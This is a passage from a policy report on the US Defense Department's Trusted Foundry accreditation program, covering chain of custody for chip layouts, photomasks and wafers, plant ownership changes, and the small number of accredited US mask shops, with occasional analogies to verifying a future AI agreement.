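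Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry, in Newport Beach, California, was on the list as a broker, despite its name. According to the footnote on Category 1B, Jazz could offer a "captive" foundry process, meaning one at a plant within its own corporate group, for unclassified chips only. The plant itself was not accredited as a foundry. The list included no explanation, but foreign ownership may have been part of the reason, since the group's parent was the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor.

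In effect, DMEA accepted some work from a plant it had not accredited because it had accredited the intermediary that placed the orders. This gave the DoD access to more processes but weaker assurance about what happened inside the plant. The conditions Jazz had to meet are not public, so it is hard to tell how much weaker the assurance was. The parties to an AI agreement might face a similar choice if a country allowed inspections of its mask brokers but not of its factories.

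### When a plant changes owner

SkyWater's plant in Bloomington, Minnesota, first received Category 1A accreditation in 2010, when it belonged to the chip company Cypress Semiconductor. In 2017 it became the basis of a new company, SkyWater. DMEA had to accredit the plant again, although it was still in the same building.

The company received the new accreditation within two weeks of its creation, according to SkyWater (2017). It covered wafer fabrication, design, wafer test and broker services, the same four areas as under Cypress. Two weeks is too short for a full security review of an unfamiliar company, so DMEA and the new owners had probably done much of the work before the sale. Keeping some of the same staff may have helped. Brad Ferguson, the contact for foundry business at the plant under Cypress, was running SkyWater's federal subsidiary by 2024, according to the NDIA briefing.

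SkyWater also advertised itself as a US-owned supplier, so foreign ownership was unlikely to delay it. GlobalFoundries, which planned to buy IBM's plants, belonged to investors in Abu Dhabi. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) records an Air Force official telling a workshop that the planned sale voided the facility clearances at both IBM sites in the program and broke the trusted supply chain. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, handled the sale. During its review, GlobalFoundries promised to take steps to keep trusted production going until at least 2018.

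The plants then returned to DMEA's list under a subsidiary called GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, with new CAGE codes. IBM kept separate entries for the services it still provided in the same towns. The East Fishkill plant now belongs to onsemi. DMEA accredited it under its new owner in October 2024, as SMT007 Magazine's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports.

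Accreditation therefore does not pass automatically to a buyer along with the building and machines. This protects the DoD from an unsuitable owner, but it also means that an ordinary business deal can interrupt the supply of trusted chips. Someone must also remain responsible for the masks at the plant while the new owner's status is uncertain. A mask register would need a rule for this, since the buyer may take possession of hundreds of mask sets that belong to the plant's customers.

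### Accredited sites in Canada and Australia

DMEA's list from late 2016 included two sites outside the United States. IBM's plant in Bromont was accredited for post-processing and packaging, and Silanna Semiconductor's site in Sydney was accredited for design, foundry services and post-processing.

Bromont joined as part of IBM's supply chain. The plant could provide the advanced packaging that IBM's trusted wafers needed. The DoD's budget papers show that the program changed the plant and its processes so that it could be cleared, but they do not describe the inspection or name the officials who carried it out.

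Silanna makes chips on sapphire instead of ordinary silicon wafers, a capability that may have been hard to find elsewhere. The University of Adelaide's *About the Facility* notes that one of the company's radio components has flown on satellites and NASA's Mars rovers. There appears to be no public account of how DMEA assessed the Sydney site.

The normal DCSA process could not have applied in full to the Canadian or Australian site, because US facility clearances are for companies in the United States. Each site's own government most likely checked its security and vouched for it. The United States has agreements with both countries on protecting each other's classified information. DMEA could then have assessed the technical procedures itself.

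If this is what happened, these two sites are the part of the program that most resembles international inspection. They are still a limited precedent, because Canada and Australia are close allies that already share intelligence with the US, and each company wanted the accreditation. An agreement on AI would need to work between rivals, and for factories whose owners might not want inspectors.

By April 2024, Bromont was the only accredited site outside the United States, according to *Canada puts $59.9M into IBM’s $1B Quebec semiconductor packaging expansion* (Hemmadi, 2024). Silanna had apparently left the program by then.

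## Custody and tracing of designs, masks and wafers

Once DMEA has accredited a site, a contractor can send it a trusted job, and the site must keep control of everything that could reveal or change the design. DMEA requires trusted suppliers to provide an assured chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when, for both classified and unclassified chips. *Trusted Foundry* (Lovejoy, 2011), a set of slides by a Sandia chip designer who used IBM's plants, describes this duty more fully and traces it to a DoD memo of January 2004. According to the slides, suppliers must maintain custody at all times and through every phase of the work, and the chain covers people, facilities, data and "artifacts", which presumably include masks, wafers and chips.

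DMEA has published little beyond this general duty, and there appear to be no public rules on where a supplier must store masks, how long it must keep them or what it must do with rejected plates.

The most specific official account is *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), from a panel of 27 experts that the Air Force's chief scientist assembled at the request of Congress. It outlines three levels of protection for confidentiality. At the lowest, a plant relies on ordinary commercial practices, such as vetting its staff and training them to notice insider threats. For sensitive but unclassified designs, it also keeps the customer's data separate, follows a procedure for scrapped wafers and restricts export-controlled information to US persons. For classified designs, engineers work on a classified network, cleared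 staff oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and packaging takes place in a protected room. Coleman calls these flows "notional", so they are not evidence of what accredited plants do.

IPC-1791, an industry standard for companies that design and make printed circuit boards, is a useful comparison because it has a published outline of what custody involves, which DMEA's program lacks. The two schemes are separate, and the standard's text includes a warning not to confuse them. Certification under IPC-1791 does not include a facility clearance. The custody chapter in IPC's *Trusted Electronic Designer, Fabricator and Assembler Requirements* (2020) covers traceability records, serial numbers, samples, destruction of scrap, repeat orders, shipping and training. The current edition, from the Global Electronics Association (2025), as IPC is now called, keeps most of these headings but replaces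 "Repeat Orders" with one on the custody of controlled unclassified information in customers' orders. A mask shop with a military job has to deal with much the same matters, although the standard can't show how DMEA expects it to do so.

### The layout file and the mask data

Suppose the contractor has finished the layout of its radar chip. Under the Trusted Access Program Office's (TAPO's) arrangement with GlobalFoundries, the customer does all the design work and the foundry starts work when it receives the layout, according to TAPO's *Foundry Flow*. The file can be in GDSII or the newer, more compact OASIS format.

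A good record of this handover would include the file's version, the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Moving even one shape in the layout changes the hash. No public DMEA rule requires hashes, but they are a common way to show that a file arrived intact.

*New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Hays, 2017), a Boeing engineer's presentation for an NDIA working group, describes how a customer's layout becomes patterned wafers. The foundry turns the layout into its own version, which goes to a mask data server. The server supplies files in MEBES, a format for mask-writing machines. The mask shop makes the plates, and the foundry uses them to pattern wafers. In the trusted flow, all of this happens inside a trusted facility. In Hays's diagram of an ordinary commercial flow, the design can leak at every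 step.

The design therefore exists in at least three electronic versions before anyone makes a plate. A hash of the contractor's file can't show that the last version is correct, because data preparation legitimately changes the shapes. To link the versions, the foundry would have to record a hash of each one, along with the software and settings that produced it. An inspector could then repeat each conversion and compare the results.

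NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), the working group's later white paper, lists three things an adversary could do with a stolen layout: use the design, alter it and return it to the foundry, or study it for ways to defeat the weapon. Limiting access helps against all three, but a record of versions helps mainly against alteration, and only if someone checks it before the mask shop starts work.

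According to the white paper, the program relies on either ITAR or Secret-level controls to restrict access. Either could exclude a foreign engineer at the foundry, while a US engineer without a clearance might be able to work on an ITAR job but not a Secret one.

Mask companies protect their customers' data because they would lose business if it leaked. Toppan's *Design Houses*, an undated marketing page from a large mask maker now called Tekscend, describes gates, badge readers, key codes and security cameras at the company's plants, restricted access to the computers that hold designs, and the company's own data network with firewalls and encryption. The same page advertises a mask operation in China. A company with sites in several countries would need to keep a trusted job's files from some of its own employees as well as from outsiders, which is probably the main purpose of the data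 segregation in Coleman's example.

IPC-1791 puts leftover design data under the same heading as physical scrap. But a mask shop needs the data to replace a damaged plate, so the sensible course would be to keep the data while the masks are in use, then delete every version, including backups, when the foundry destroys the last plate.

### Writing and inspecting the plates

The mask shop takes a blank from its stock, writes the pattern on it and inspects the result. To make the mask traceable, staff would record the blank's serial number, the version of the mask data, the machine, the operator, the time, the inspection results and any repairs. Much of this information is also commercially useful, because it helps the shop find out why a mask failed.

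Cleared staff may not have to do all the work. In Coleman's example for classified designs, they only oversee the handling. This fits IBM's original contract, which required clearances only for employees whose work needed them. A worker who inspects a plate sees detailed images of the pattern, while one who moves a closed box between machines learns little about the chip.

A rejected mask needs as much protection as a good one, because it may have only a single defect, with the rest of the pattern intact. It carries only one layer, so it is worth less to a spy than a full set or a finished chip. But a mask for a wiring layer would help someone reconstruct the circuit, and a thief could collect rejects over several orders.

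A mask shop can destroy a mask's pattern by stripping the film off the glass or breaking up the plate. IPC-1791's heading on scrap covers partly finished layers and panels, which are the closest thing in circuit-board production to a rejected mask. If the chip's design is classified, the government's general rules on destroying classified material should also apply to the plate.

Engineers may want to keep a reject for a few weeks to study the defect. The plate then becomes a sample, and the record should name the person responsible for it and the date by which they must destroy it. Spare plates, unlike rejects, are usable. If the contractor orders a second copy of a heavily used plate, the copy needs its own serial number, because if both plates had the same number, one could disappear without leaving a gap in the list.

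### Shipping, storing and reusing the masks

The purchasing terms of SkyWater (2023), an accredited foundry, give some idea of the paperwork that could accompany a shipment. They apply to SkyWater's suppliers in general and set no special rules for masks or trusted jobs. Each shipment from an approved supplier must come with a signed certificate listing the order number, part number and revision, any serial numbers, the lot code, the quantities ordered and shipped, and the name of any subcontractor. The supplier must vouch for the goods without qualification, and SkyWater rejects phrases such as "to the best of our knowledge".

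A foundry could use a certificate like this to check that the right plates had arrived, but not to find out how many plates the mask shop had written in total, because the certificate covers only those ordered and shipped.

The customer may never receive the masks it pays for. In 2016, the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Prototype Runs* stated that the office (TAPO) contracted with GlobalFoundries to build the masks for a prototype run and guaranteed the customer at least two wafers. The current version, *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs*, mentions only wafers. Neither page lists masks among the goods the customer receives, so the masks probably stay at the foundry, as they often do in commercial work.

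Staff or automated equipment take a mask out of storage when a batch of wafers reaches the layer that the mask prints. A storage record would include when the mask left and came back, which machine used it and which wafers it printed. Foundries need most of this information anyway, because printing with the wrong mask ruins wafers. For a trusted job, cleared staff could concentrate on exceptions, such as a mask that left storage when no wafers were waiting for it.

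Masks sometimes leave the foundry for cleaning or repair. SkyWater's terms require suppliers to protect any property they hold that belongs to SkyWater, its customers or the government, to report any loss or damage, and to keep a record of what happened. These terms would presumably cover a customer's mask at an outside repair shop.

Reuse of masks is harder to trace. TAPO requires a prototype run before production, and if the prototype works, the foundry may be able to use the same masks for the production wafers. It may use them again five years later, when the contractor needs spare parts. Neither run needs a new mask, so neither would appear in a log of mask making. The foundry would need to record who authorised each run and for how many wafers. The "Repeat Orders" heading in the 2020 edition of IPC-1791 suggests that circuit-board makers recognised a similar problem.

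The contractor eventually has to decide whether to destroy the mask set. Destroying it removes the risk of theft, but the contractor would have to buy a new set if it later needed more chips. The contractor could instead ask for the masks back, but it would need a clean, secure place to store them and would have to return them to a suitable foundry to use them. DMEA has no public rule on this, so the choice presumably depends on the contract or the supplier's custody plan.

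### Wafers, packaging and testing

Trusted wafers can share a production line with commercial ones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM to provide trusted and secure integrated circuit manufacturing to U.S. military* describes a $275 million deal for classified and trusted masks and wafers made within an "open" commercial environment. Coleman's panel concluded that protecting classified designs depends on how data is handled and does not require separate lines.

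Foundries process wafers in lots, often of 25, and normally mark each wafer with an identifying code. The factory's software logs each lot's progress through hundreds of steps. If the log includes the serial number of each mask used, an investigator who later found a faulty mask could identify the wafers it patterned and the chips made from them.

A scrapped wafer can reveal more than a scrapped plate because it may contain many layers, or even hundreds of complete chips. Coleman lists a wafer scrap procedure among the examples for sensitive unclassified work but gives no details. At a minimum, staff would have to count the scrapped wafers and destroy them thoroughly enough that nobody could use or study the chips.

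Suppose the contractor orders 25 wafers of its radar chip, and the foundry starts 28 in case some fail. One breaks and the foundry ships 25, leaving two good spares. Unless the record shows what happened to those two, nobody can tell whether the foundry was being cautious or overbuilding. TAPO's prototype runs can also produce spares, since in 2016 customers could pay for wafers beyond the guaranteed two. TAPO does not explain on its pages what happens to extra wafers that nobody buys. The DoD has since looked for signs of overproduction in the factory's own data, which would make it less dependent on the foundry's count.

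Custody is also harder when several customers share a wafer and its masks, as in a multi-project run. TAPO typically gives these customers loose chips instead of whole wafers, which would contain other customers' designs. One customer can't have the masks destroyed while another still needs them, and the foundry has to protect the whole mask set to the standard that its most sensitive design requires.

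The chips and wafers from these prototype runs are typically untested, and TAPO offers only limited packaging and testing, so the contractor must often arrange further handovers, which may be riskier than the earlier ones. Coleman's panel rated the risk of someone altering a chip as high during packaging and testing, but medium to low during mask and wafer production.

The number of items to track also grows at this stage. If each of the 25 wafers holds 400 chips, the packaging company and test house have 10,000 chips to account for. If 9,200 pass, the other 800 still contain the design, and some may work well enough for a dishonest dealer to sell. The test house should return or destroy all 800 and record the number. It should do the same with any samples it sends to a laboratory.

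Commercial chip companies are also taking more interest in these records. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance*, a 2026 article from the chip industry's trade association, calls for a secure and searchable record of every major action from wafer fabrication to distribution. This record would start after the mask shop has finished its work, so a company could follow the advice in full and still have no record of its rejected plates.

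### Accounting for a 40-plate set

An invented example shows how the records for a mask set should fit together. The radar chip needs 40 plates. The mask shop writes all 40, finds that three have defects it can't repair, and writes those three layers again. It destroys the three defective plates and ships 40 good ones. The foundry keeps 30 near its printing machines and 10 in a storeroom.

Some months later, a technician damages one of the plates, and the contractor finds an error in another layer. The mask shop supplies two replacements. The foundry destroys the damaged plate but stores the outdated one, because the contractor might still need chips of the original version.

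| Event | Written | In use | Stored | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask shop writes 40 plates, and 3 fail inspection | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Mask shop rewrites 3 layers and destroys the rejects | 43 | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| Foundry receives the set and puts 30 plates into use | 43 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Foundry destroys a damaged plate and receives a replacement | 44 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Foundry receives a corrected plate and stores the old one | 45 | 30 | 11 | 4 |

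The number of plates written should always equal the total in use, stored and destroyed. By the end, 45 plates have been written, of which 30 are in use, 11 are stored and 4 have been destroyed.

Suppose an employee of the mask shop takes home one of the three rejects. An auditor who visited only the foundry would find its records in order, because it received 40 plates and still has them. The delivery certificate is also correct, with 40 plates ordered and 40 shipped. The theft shows up only when someone compares the 43 plates in the mask shop's writing log with the 40 it shipped and the two it destroyed.

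Other losses would show up in different records. If a plate went missing in transit, the certificate would list a serial number that the foundry never logged on arrival. If one went missing from the storeroom, a physical count would find 10 plates instead of 11. The outdated plate is the easiest to lose this way because nobody needs it for production, and it could be gone for months before the next count.

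A count of plates can also match the records after a theft, because the thief could leave a worthless plate in place of the stolen one. Auditors therefore need to check serial numbers and compare at least some of the patterns with the mask data. A mask shop employee could also record a rejected plate as destroyed and keep it, which would be harder if a second person had to witness the destruction.

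None of these checks would find a plate that the mask shop never logged. According to UNTP, a United Nations protocol for supply-chain records, comparing companies' records will expose declared quantities that don't add up, but it won't reveal undeclared material, because every ledger still balances. To find that material, inspectors have to look for implausible yields or test the goods physically.

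Counting a mask shop's blanks provides an extra check on its records. If the shop bought 50 blanks for a job and logged 45 plates, it should have five left. If it has four, someone may have made a plate without logging it, or broken a blank without noting it. A shop that secretly bought more blanks would pass this check. That weakness matters more for a register meant to catch deliberate evasion than for a program of willing suppliers.

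### When one supplier is not accredited

If the contractor uses an accredited foundry but buys the masks from an unaccredited shop, the foundry can still count and inspect the 40 plates it receives. But DMEA has not examined the mask shop's controls, so the contractor has little reason to trust the shop's count of 43 plates written, its account of the rejects or its list of people who opened the files. If a mask shop employee copied the layout, later accredited steps can't make it secret again.

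Hays considers the reverse case, in which a trusted mask shop supplies an ordinary commercial foundry. He concludes that this removes some risks but not others. The foundry receives the layout to prepare the data and later has the finished masks and wafers, so its staff could still copy the design or print extra wafers.

A buyer can reduce the gap through its contracts. SkyWater requires its suppliers to pass its terms on to their own subcontractors and to give 90 days' notice before they move production or change the process. They must also let SkyWater, its customers and government representatives inspect any stage of the work at any time, including at subcontractors' sites. These rights have little value unless someone with the right expertise uses them. DMEA has already examined an accredited supplier's procedures, so the contractor does not have to organise an inspection itself.

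The contractor can also check finished chips by delayering. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with the layout. Hays estimated the cost at about $200,000 for a chip five millimetres square, made with a 14-nanometre process. Because delayering destroys the chip, the contractor can check only samples, and Hays was unsure whether to take them from every lot or every wafer. The laboratory also sees enough to reconstruct the design, so it becomes part of the chain of custody.

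Delayering can find a change to the circuit, but it doesn't help if the design has leaked, so the working group also looked at ways to show an unaccredited supplier less of the design. One is functional disaggregation, in which engineers divide the circuit between two or more chips so that only the sensitive one needs a trusted foundry. Another is split fabrication, in which one plant makes the transistors and a second adds the wiring. Hays saw no near-term prospect of combining an advanced, unaccredited plant with an older, trusted one, partly because each pairing amounts to a new manufacturing process.

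Both methods also complicate custody. Disaggregation produces a separate design and set of chips for each part of the circuit, while split fabrication sends half-finished wafers from one company to another. NDIA's white paper concluded that the contractor still needed a trusted foundry if the chip's logic itself had to stay secret.

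## 2014–2026: the sale of IBM's plants and the accredited mask shops

A contractor can keep a job among accredited companies only if at least one is accredited for each step. Until 2015, IBM was the only one for the most advanced chips. The choice of mask suppliers has also been limited. DMEA had accredited only two mask shops by 2016, and the owner of one of them sold mask-making equipment to a Japanese-owned company in 2019.

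### IBM and 63 other suppliers

The DoD had 64 trusted suppliers in August 2014, according to Mak. Besides IBM, 15 of them could fabricate chips, but only with older processes. Industry officials reported little use of any supplier except IBM. GAO staff analysed data on how much work the suppliers received, but Mak's public testimony does not include the figures.

IBM completed the transfer of its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in July 2015, nine months after announcing it. GAO staff considered the other accredited suppliers, US-owned foundries with leading-edge plants, and foundries abroad as near-term replacements, but found no alternative to what IBM had provided. The DoD judged the details too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't tell what ruled out each option.

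The GAO also looked at better ways of verifying finished chips, different manufacturing methods and a government-owned plant. Mak testified that all of these longer-term options had risks and limitations. One limitation of a government-owned plant was its cost. A leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run, while the Department of Defense budgeted $49.2 million for DMEA's entire Trusted Foundry project in fiscal 2016.

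The sale exposed the DoD's reliance on IBM even though the plants stayed open. The DoD had nowhere else to send its most advanced orders, so its future access to IBM's technology became uncertain once the plants had a new owner. Blocking the sale would probably not have helped, because a block could not have made IBM keep investing in a business it wanted to leave.

The DoD instead moved its contract to the new owner, as the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) describes. IBM had begun a second ten-year contract in 2014, again made up of one-year options. GlobalFoundries formed a US subsidiary that signed a Special Security Agreement, which limits a foreign owner's control over a cleared company. TAPO then transferred the rest of IBM's contract to the subsidiary on the same terms.

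The DoD continued to receive chips after the transfer, but it was as dependent on GlobalFoundries as it had been on IBM. Either side could end the contract each year. The institute estimated that the contract brought in less than 2 per cent of GlobalFoundries' revenue and noted that the company had not made a profit since its founding in 2009. Three years after the sale, the DoD still had no plan in case it lost this supplier.

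The institute compared five ways to prepare for that loss. The DoD could invite new bids for the contract, build its own foundry, buy GlobalFoundries' plants, use split fabrication or settle for off-the-shelf chips. The institute recommended split fabrication, as it had in 2015. A commercial plant would make the transistors and a government plant would add the wiring, so the DoD could change its commercial partner without losing the trusted part of the process. Hays had been more doubtful about pairing advanced commercial plants with trusted ones. The government plant would have needed a trusted source of masks for the wiring layers.

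GlobalFoundries stayed, although the institute had thought it would probably leave. In 2026, the company's *From Fab to the Field* still describes its plants in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, as accredited. (Burlington is the industry's name for the plant in nearby Essex Junction.) However, according to AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Sells Off Photomask Assets to Toppan*, the company stopped developing leading-edge processes in August 2018 and began selling businesses it no longer needed.

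Meanwhile, the Department of Defense spent more on the problem. It put funding for DMEA's Trusted Foundry project at $129.2 million in fiscal 2018, more than twice the 2016 figure. A separate budget line grew from $7 million in fiscal 2016 to $69 million in fiscal 2017. That included $47.8 million for research into new ways of trusting chips, including those from commercial plants, $19.2 million for testing and standards, and $2 million for masks.

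### The two accredited mask shops of 2016

By October 2016, DMEA's list had grown to 78 suppliers. (The year 2017 in the heading is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying map is dated 17 October 2016.) More than 40 sites were accredited for design and 21 for foundry services.

Only two sites, GlobalFoundries' plant in Essex Junction and Photronics' plant in Allen, Texas, were accredited for mask manufacturing. The Photronics plant was also accredited for mask data parsing, so a contractor could get both services there. The only other site accredited for parsing was IBM's remaining operation in Essex Junction.

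The list of accredited suppliers had grown, but in January 2016 it still had the same two mask shops. The suppliers that joined over the next nine months included four Lockheed Martin design offices but no mask shop.

Essex Junction was the only one of the 21 foundry sites also accredited to make masks. The other 20, including DMEA's own chip plant in California, had to get their masks from Essex Junction or Allen to complete a trusted flow, unless they drew the pattern directly onto the wafer.

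The two shops were probably not interchangeable. Essex Junction began as IBM's own mask shop, and the most advanced process in DMEA's table of accredited foundry processes was 32 nanometres, so the shop may well have made masks at least that fine. Photronics sold masks to many foundries, but the trusted masks it made in Allen were probably coarser. The DoD's budget papers describe a need for trusted masks below 130 nanometres for use at other foundries, and Allen would have met that need if it could already make such masks under trusted conditions.

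The Allen site had also struggled. The Department of Labor's *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2011) made workers there eligible for federal help for people who lose work because of foreign trade. So half of the country's accredited mask-making sites had recently faced the pressures that were moving chip production abroad.

### A plan for trusted masks at 14 nanometres

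The government knew about the shortage. A 2016 National Academies Press volume mentions that federal investment in new trusted mask capabilities had begun. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017), a budget request for fiscal 2018, sets out the plan for DMEA to pay an existing commercial mask company to add a Secret-level operation that could make masks for processes down to 14 nanometres.

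The new operation was for contractors that used commercial foundries instead of the DoD's trusted one. It would protect the design while the company prepared the data and made the masks, and include a way to authenticate the finished plates. A contractor could then send trusted masks to several foundries and depend less on GlobalFoundries. But as Hays pointed out, an ordinary foundry could still misuse the design.

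The Department of Defense planned to spend $7.2 million on equipment under Title III of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government pay for domestic production capacity. It also planned to spend $2 million on staff and support in fiscal 2017, and the fiscal 2018 request continued this each year through 2022. The total would have been $19.2 million, a small sum for an industry with such expensive machines. The plan was feasible only because the company would already have an advanced mask shop, paid for by its commercial business.

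These are planned figures, and the budget papers don't name the company or record an award. According to the papers, the DoD planned to judge the project by counting the masks made, the weapons programs and foundries served, and the process nodes covered. Those counts would show whether contractors wanted the service, but not whether a plate was missing or a file had been altered.

### The sale of Essex Junction's mask equipment

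GlobalFoundries kept the Vermont mask shop for four years. On 13 August 2019, Toppan Photomasks and GlobalFoundries (2019) announced that Toppan would acquire "certain assets" of the shop and supply GlobalFoundries with masks under a multi-year agreement. Toppan Photomasks, now called Tekscend, was then a subsidiary of Toppan Printing in Tokyo.

GlobalFoundries may have kept some of the equipment, since the wording doesn't rule it out. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Week in Review* quotes GlobalFoundries officials as saying the company was "transferring its mask tools and operations to Toppan", which suggests a more complete withdrawal. The companies said in Vermont Business Magazine's *GlobalFoundries transfers photomask services to Japanese firm* that the plant lost no jobs, so the mask shop's staff presumably moved to other work there.

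Reports differ on where the equipment went. AnandTech says it went to the Advanced Mask Technology Center in Dresden, Germany, which Toppan and GlobalFoundries owned jointly. *GloFo sells mask-making assets to Toppan* (2019) says Toppan moved the equipment it bought to its own plants around the world, while GlobalFoundries sent other tools to Dresden. It also says the deal would allow Toppan to expand its plant in Round Rock, Texas.

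None of these reports mentions trusted masks. DMEA accredits sites, so Essex Junction's accreditation could not have moved to Texas or Germany with the machines. The plant's present accreditation doesn't show that it still makes masks, because in 2016 it also held accreditation as a foundry, as a broker and for post-processing, and it could have kept those without a mask shop.

GlobalFoundries and Toppan Photomasks (2018) described the Dresden mask shop as a source of high-end masks for GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, which DMEA has since accredited. Sending a classified American design to a German mask shop with a Japanese co-owner would be awkward, so the Malta plant presumably gets masks for trusted orders elsewhere, most likely from Photronics.

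### The US mask shops in 2026

Photronics makes its most advanced US masks in Boise, Idaho, not in Allen. In August 2025, Photronics (2025) announced that it had installed a multi-beam mask writer in Boise, a machine that draws with many electron beams at once. It called this the first such machine in production at an independent US mask maker. Its chief executive said the installation would support "U.S. Government Trusted and commercial advanced photomask applications".

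The capital T suggests that he meant the DoD program, but a press release isn't proof that DMEA has accredited Boise. The site was not on the 2016 list. Photronics does resemble the company in the DoD's plan, because it calls Boise the only high-end independent mask plant in the country. Photronics executives said on the *PLAB Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was making masks for 12- and 14-nanometre logic chips in high volume in the United States, and that customers were testing its masks for processes of 8 nanometres and below.

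Photronics is expanding its Allen site to make masks for older processes, from 90 to 40 nanometres, and plans to start volume production in 2027. It wants Allen to take over simpler work from Boise, which is short of capacity. The expansion could be useful to the DoD because many weapons depend on older chips, but Photronics presented it as a response to demand from US chip plants in general.

The other important site is Tekscend's plant in Round Rock. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Tekscend Photomask* (2026) reports a state grant of $15.2 million towards an expansion costing more than $223 million. The project will raise capacity by over 40 per cent and extend the plant's range to 12 nanometres, which would then overlap with Boise's. The plant's president said the expansion would serve commercial and research customers,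 and did not mention trusted work.

The quality certificate described on Tekscend Photomask's *ISO9001* page does not prove that the plant is a trusted supplier, because a private certification company issued it under an international quality standard and DMEA had no part in it. The certificate covers "Manufacture of Photomasks and Secure Product", but the page doesn't define "Secure Product", which could refer to something other than masks.

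| Site | Owner in 2026 | Masks | Evidence of DMEA accreditation for masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex Junction, Vermont | GlobalFoundries | Sold mask equipment to Toppan in 2019 | On the 2016 list, but probably lapsed |
| Allen, Texas | Photronics | Expanding at 90 to 40 nm | On the 2016 list; current status unconfirmed |
| Boise, Idaho | Photronics | 12 and 14 nm in volume | Company refers to "Trusted" work; not on the 2016 list |
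| Round Rock, Texas | Tekscend | Expanding to 12 nm | None; not on the 2016 list |

DMEA still includes mask manufacturing among the services it accredits. A contractor would need to check the agency's current list of suppliers before treating Allen or Boise as trusted. If both have accreditation, Photronics may be the only company making trusted masks in the United States, and a sale of the company or a change in its strategy could affect both sites at once.

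### Why so few mask shops take part

There are few candidates to begin with. Photronics explains that many chip companies closed or sold their own mask shops because the machines became too complex and expensive, and the companies did not make enough masks to use them fully. GlobalFoundries' sale of its Vermont equipment fits this pattern. Some chip makers have since invested heavily in their own shops, but these mainly serve their owners and rarely sell masks to other chip makers.

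The DoD also offers little business to a company that must keep such machines busy. Photronics had sales of $225 million in the quarter it reported in February 2026. At that rate, the $2 million a year in the DoD's plan would be about 0.2 per cent of its annual sales. A military job can still be worthwhile if the customer pays for the extra security, but a mask shop has no reason to buy new machines for it.

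Large mask companies save money by sharing work between countries, but trusted jobs are hard to share this way. Tekscend's German subsidiary runs a data preparation centre, and the group also makes masks in Shanghai, Taiwan and South Korea. Photronics supports foreign customers from both its US and overseas plants. A trusted job needs its own files, systems and approved staff, kept apart from this network. A company can't pass the work to a foreign plant when its US site is busy.

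Some customers also want their first masks within a day, so a mask shop can't easily wait for a cleared employee to come on shift. It could employ enough cleared staff to cover every shift, but they would often have no trusted work to do.

Foreign ownership is a further obstacle for Tekscend, whose head office is in Tokyo, but BAE's accreditation shows that a company can overcome it. Photronics is American but has two plants in China, one of them a joint venture with Japan's Dai Nippon Printing. DMEA accepted its Allen site despite the company's foreign business, so overseas plants do not rule out a US site, though they give security officials more connections to examine.

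Demand may also be weak because few buyers ask a mask shop directly to join the program. A contractor that has chosen an unaccredited foundry may see little benefit in paying extra for a trusted mask, and one that has chosen an accredited foundry may leave the foundry to arrange the masks.

### What happens when a mask shop leaves

Suppose the contractor gets the masks for its radar chip from one of two accredited shops, and that shop closes. The foundry can keep printing wafers with the existing masks until one wears out or the contractor changes the design. To make new masks, the remaining shop needs the mask data, the correct version of every layer and machines that can match the original masks, so it can't help if it only makes coarser ones.

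Even a capable shop may not be able to start at once. Photronics and a new customer normally have to qualify its masks first by checking that they work in the customer's plant, which takes engineers' time and test wafers. On the 2026 earnings call, an executive said that high-end customers in China had little interest in qualifying a fourth or fifth mask supplier. A foundry might be equally reluctant to qualify another supplier for a few military orders.

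The Allen expansion suggests that going from equipment installation to volume production takes roughly a year at an established site with experienced staff. In February 2026, Photronics had a finished cleanroom and was installing equipment. It expected customers to complete their qualification checks in the second half of the year and volume production to begin in 2027. A shop new to trusted work would also need clearances and accreditation, although it could seek these while customers were testing its masks.

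In the meantime, the contractor could wait, redesign the chip for a process with available masks, or use an unaccredited mask shop with other protections. The last choice is probably the quickest and would keep the radar in production, but the contractor would have to send its layout to a company whose handling of files, rejected plates and spare copies DMEA had never examined.

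## 2017–2023: the dispute over cleared staff and production data

In 2017, a contractor that needed an advanced chip had no accredited foundry to make it. GlobalFoundries' 32-nanometre process was the finest in the program, and the other accredited foundries went no finer than 90 nanometres, according to NDIA's working group. Commercial customers could already order chips at 14 and 16 nanometres. The group saw a looming crisis and feared that weapons programs would request more and more waivers from Instruction 5200.44, which requires custom military chips to come from accredited suppliers.

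DoD officials began looking for a way to use foundries whose staff had no clearances. Chip factories already record what happens to each wafer so that engineers can trace faults. The officials hoped to use these records to check that nobody had altered a chip or made extra ones. They called the approach quantifiable assurance. Over the next six years, its supporters and the defenders of accreditation disagreed about how far it could replace the program.

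### Why advanced foundries stayed out

Small orders were the main reason advanced foundries were reluctant to join the program. A foundry that joins has to clear its site and some of its staff, and an advanced foundry would have to do this for a customer that might want only a few dozen wafers. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), leading chip companies do not seek the DoD's business and sometimes actively avoid it. Combining orders has mostly failed to change this. The National Academies found that even an increase from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would be too small for a modern development cycle.

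Most of the plants that had the technology were also ineligible for accreditation. Glum writes that DMEA could accredit only companies owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. GlobalFoundries had avoided the ownership condition by using its US subsidiary, but a US subsidiary would not have made a plant in Taiwan or South Korea eligible. GlobalFoundries was the DoD's most advanced trusted supplier, and it was certain to fall further behind after it stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres in 2018.

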